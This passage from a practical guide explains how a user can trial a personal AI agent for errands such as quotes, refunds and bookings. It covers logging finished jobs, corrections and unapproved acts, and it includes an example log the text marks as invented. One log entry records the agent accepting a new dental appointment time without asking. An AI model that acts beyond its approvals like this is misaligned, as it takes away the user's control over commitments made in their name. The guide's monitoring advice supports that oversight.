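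The list should include some jobs that no app handles well, such as collecting quotes or pursuing a refund. MBI Deep Dives suggests that personal agents are probably most useful for these jobs, and Muñoz's and Bhatia's successes fit that view.

Before starting, the user opts out of training and sets the standing instruction on approvals. In the first week, the user links no accounts, forwards single emails and types in whatever details a job needs. If that goes well, the user links one account in the second week and sees whether it helps enough to justify the access.

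To test a morning digest, a user can toss a coin each morning to decide whether to work from the digest or the inbox. On digest days, the user also checks the inbox in the evening to count the messages the digest missed, but logs that time separately because the check is only needed for the trial.

Each job gets one line in the log. A job counts as finished only if evidence outside the chat confirms it, such as a confirmation email from the restaurant. A correction is anything the user had to fix or explain again. An unapproved act is anything the agent sent, bought, booked, cancelled or signed up for without a yes, even if it did no harm. To find unapproved acts, the user spends a few minutes each evening checking Gmail's Sent folder, the calendar and the card account. The user also has the agent copy them on emails it sends from its own address.

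The entries below are invented.

| Job | Finished? | Corrections | Unapproved acts | Minutes by hand (estimate) | Minutes with the agent | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three quotes for a boiler service | Yes | 1 | 0 | 45 | 12 | 33 |
| Five morning digests | Yes | 1 (a missed bill) | 0 | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Table for two | No, the site blocked the agent | 0 | 0 | 5 | 14 | −9 |
| Refund for a lost parcel | Yes | 2 | 0 | 30 | 16 | 14 |
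| New time for a dental appointment | Yes | 0 | 1 (accepted a time without asking) | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 4 of 5 | 4 | 1 | 140 | 83 | 57 |

The minutes with the agent include writing the request, answering questions and checking the result. This user appears to have saved nearly an hour on the jobs themselves, but setup took 25 minutes and the evening checks took 42, at three minutes a day, so the user ended up ten minutes worse off. Setup happens only once, so another two weeks like these would save 15 minutes. Someone with only five small jobs every two weeks may not gain much, but one job like the music supplies could save two hours.

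If the agent spends money or contacts someone without permission, the user should stop giving it that kind of job, however much time it saves, until a firmer limit is in place, such as a Gmail link that can't send. A log of 20 jobs with no unapproved acts is only modest reassurance, because the true rate of such acts could still plausibly be as high as 14%. It makes sense to add permissions one at a time and keep the log going after each.
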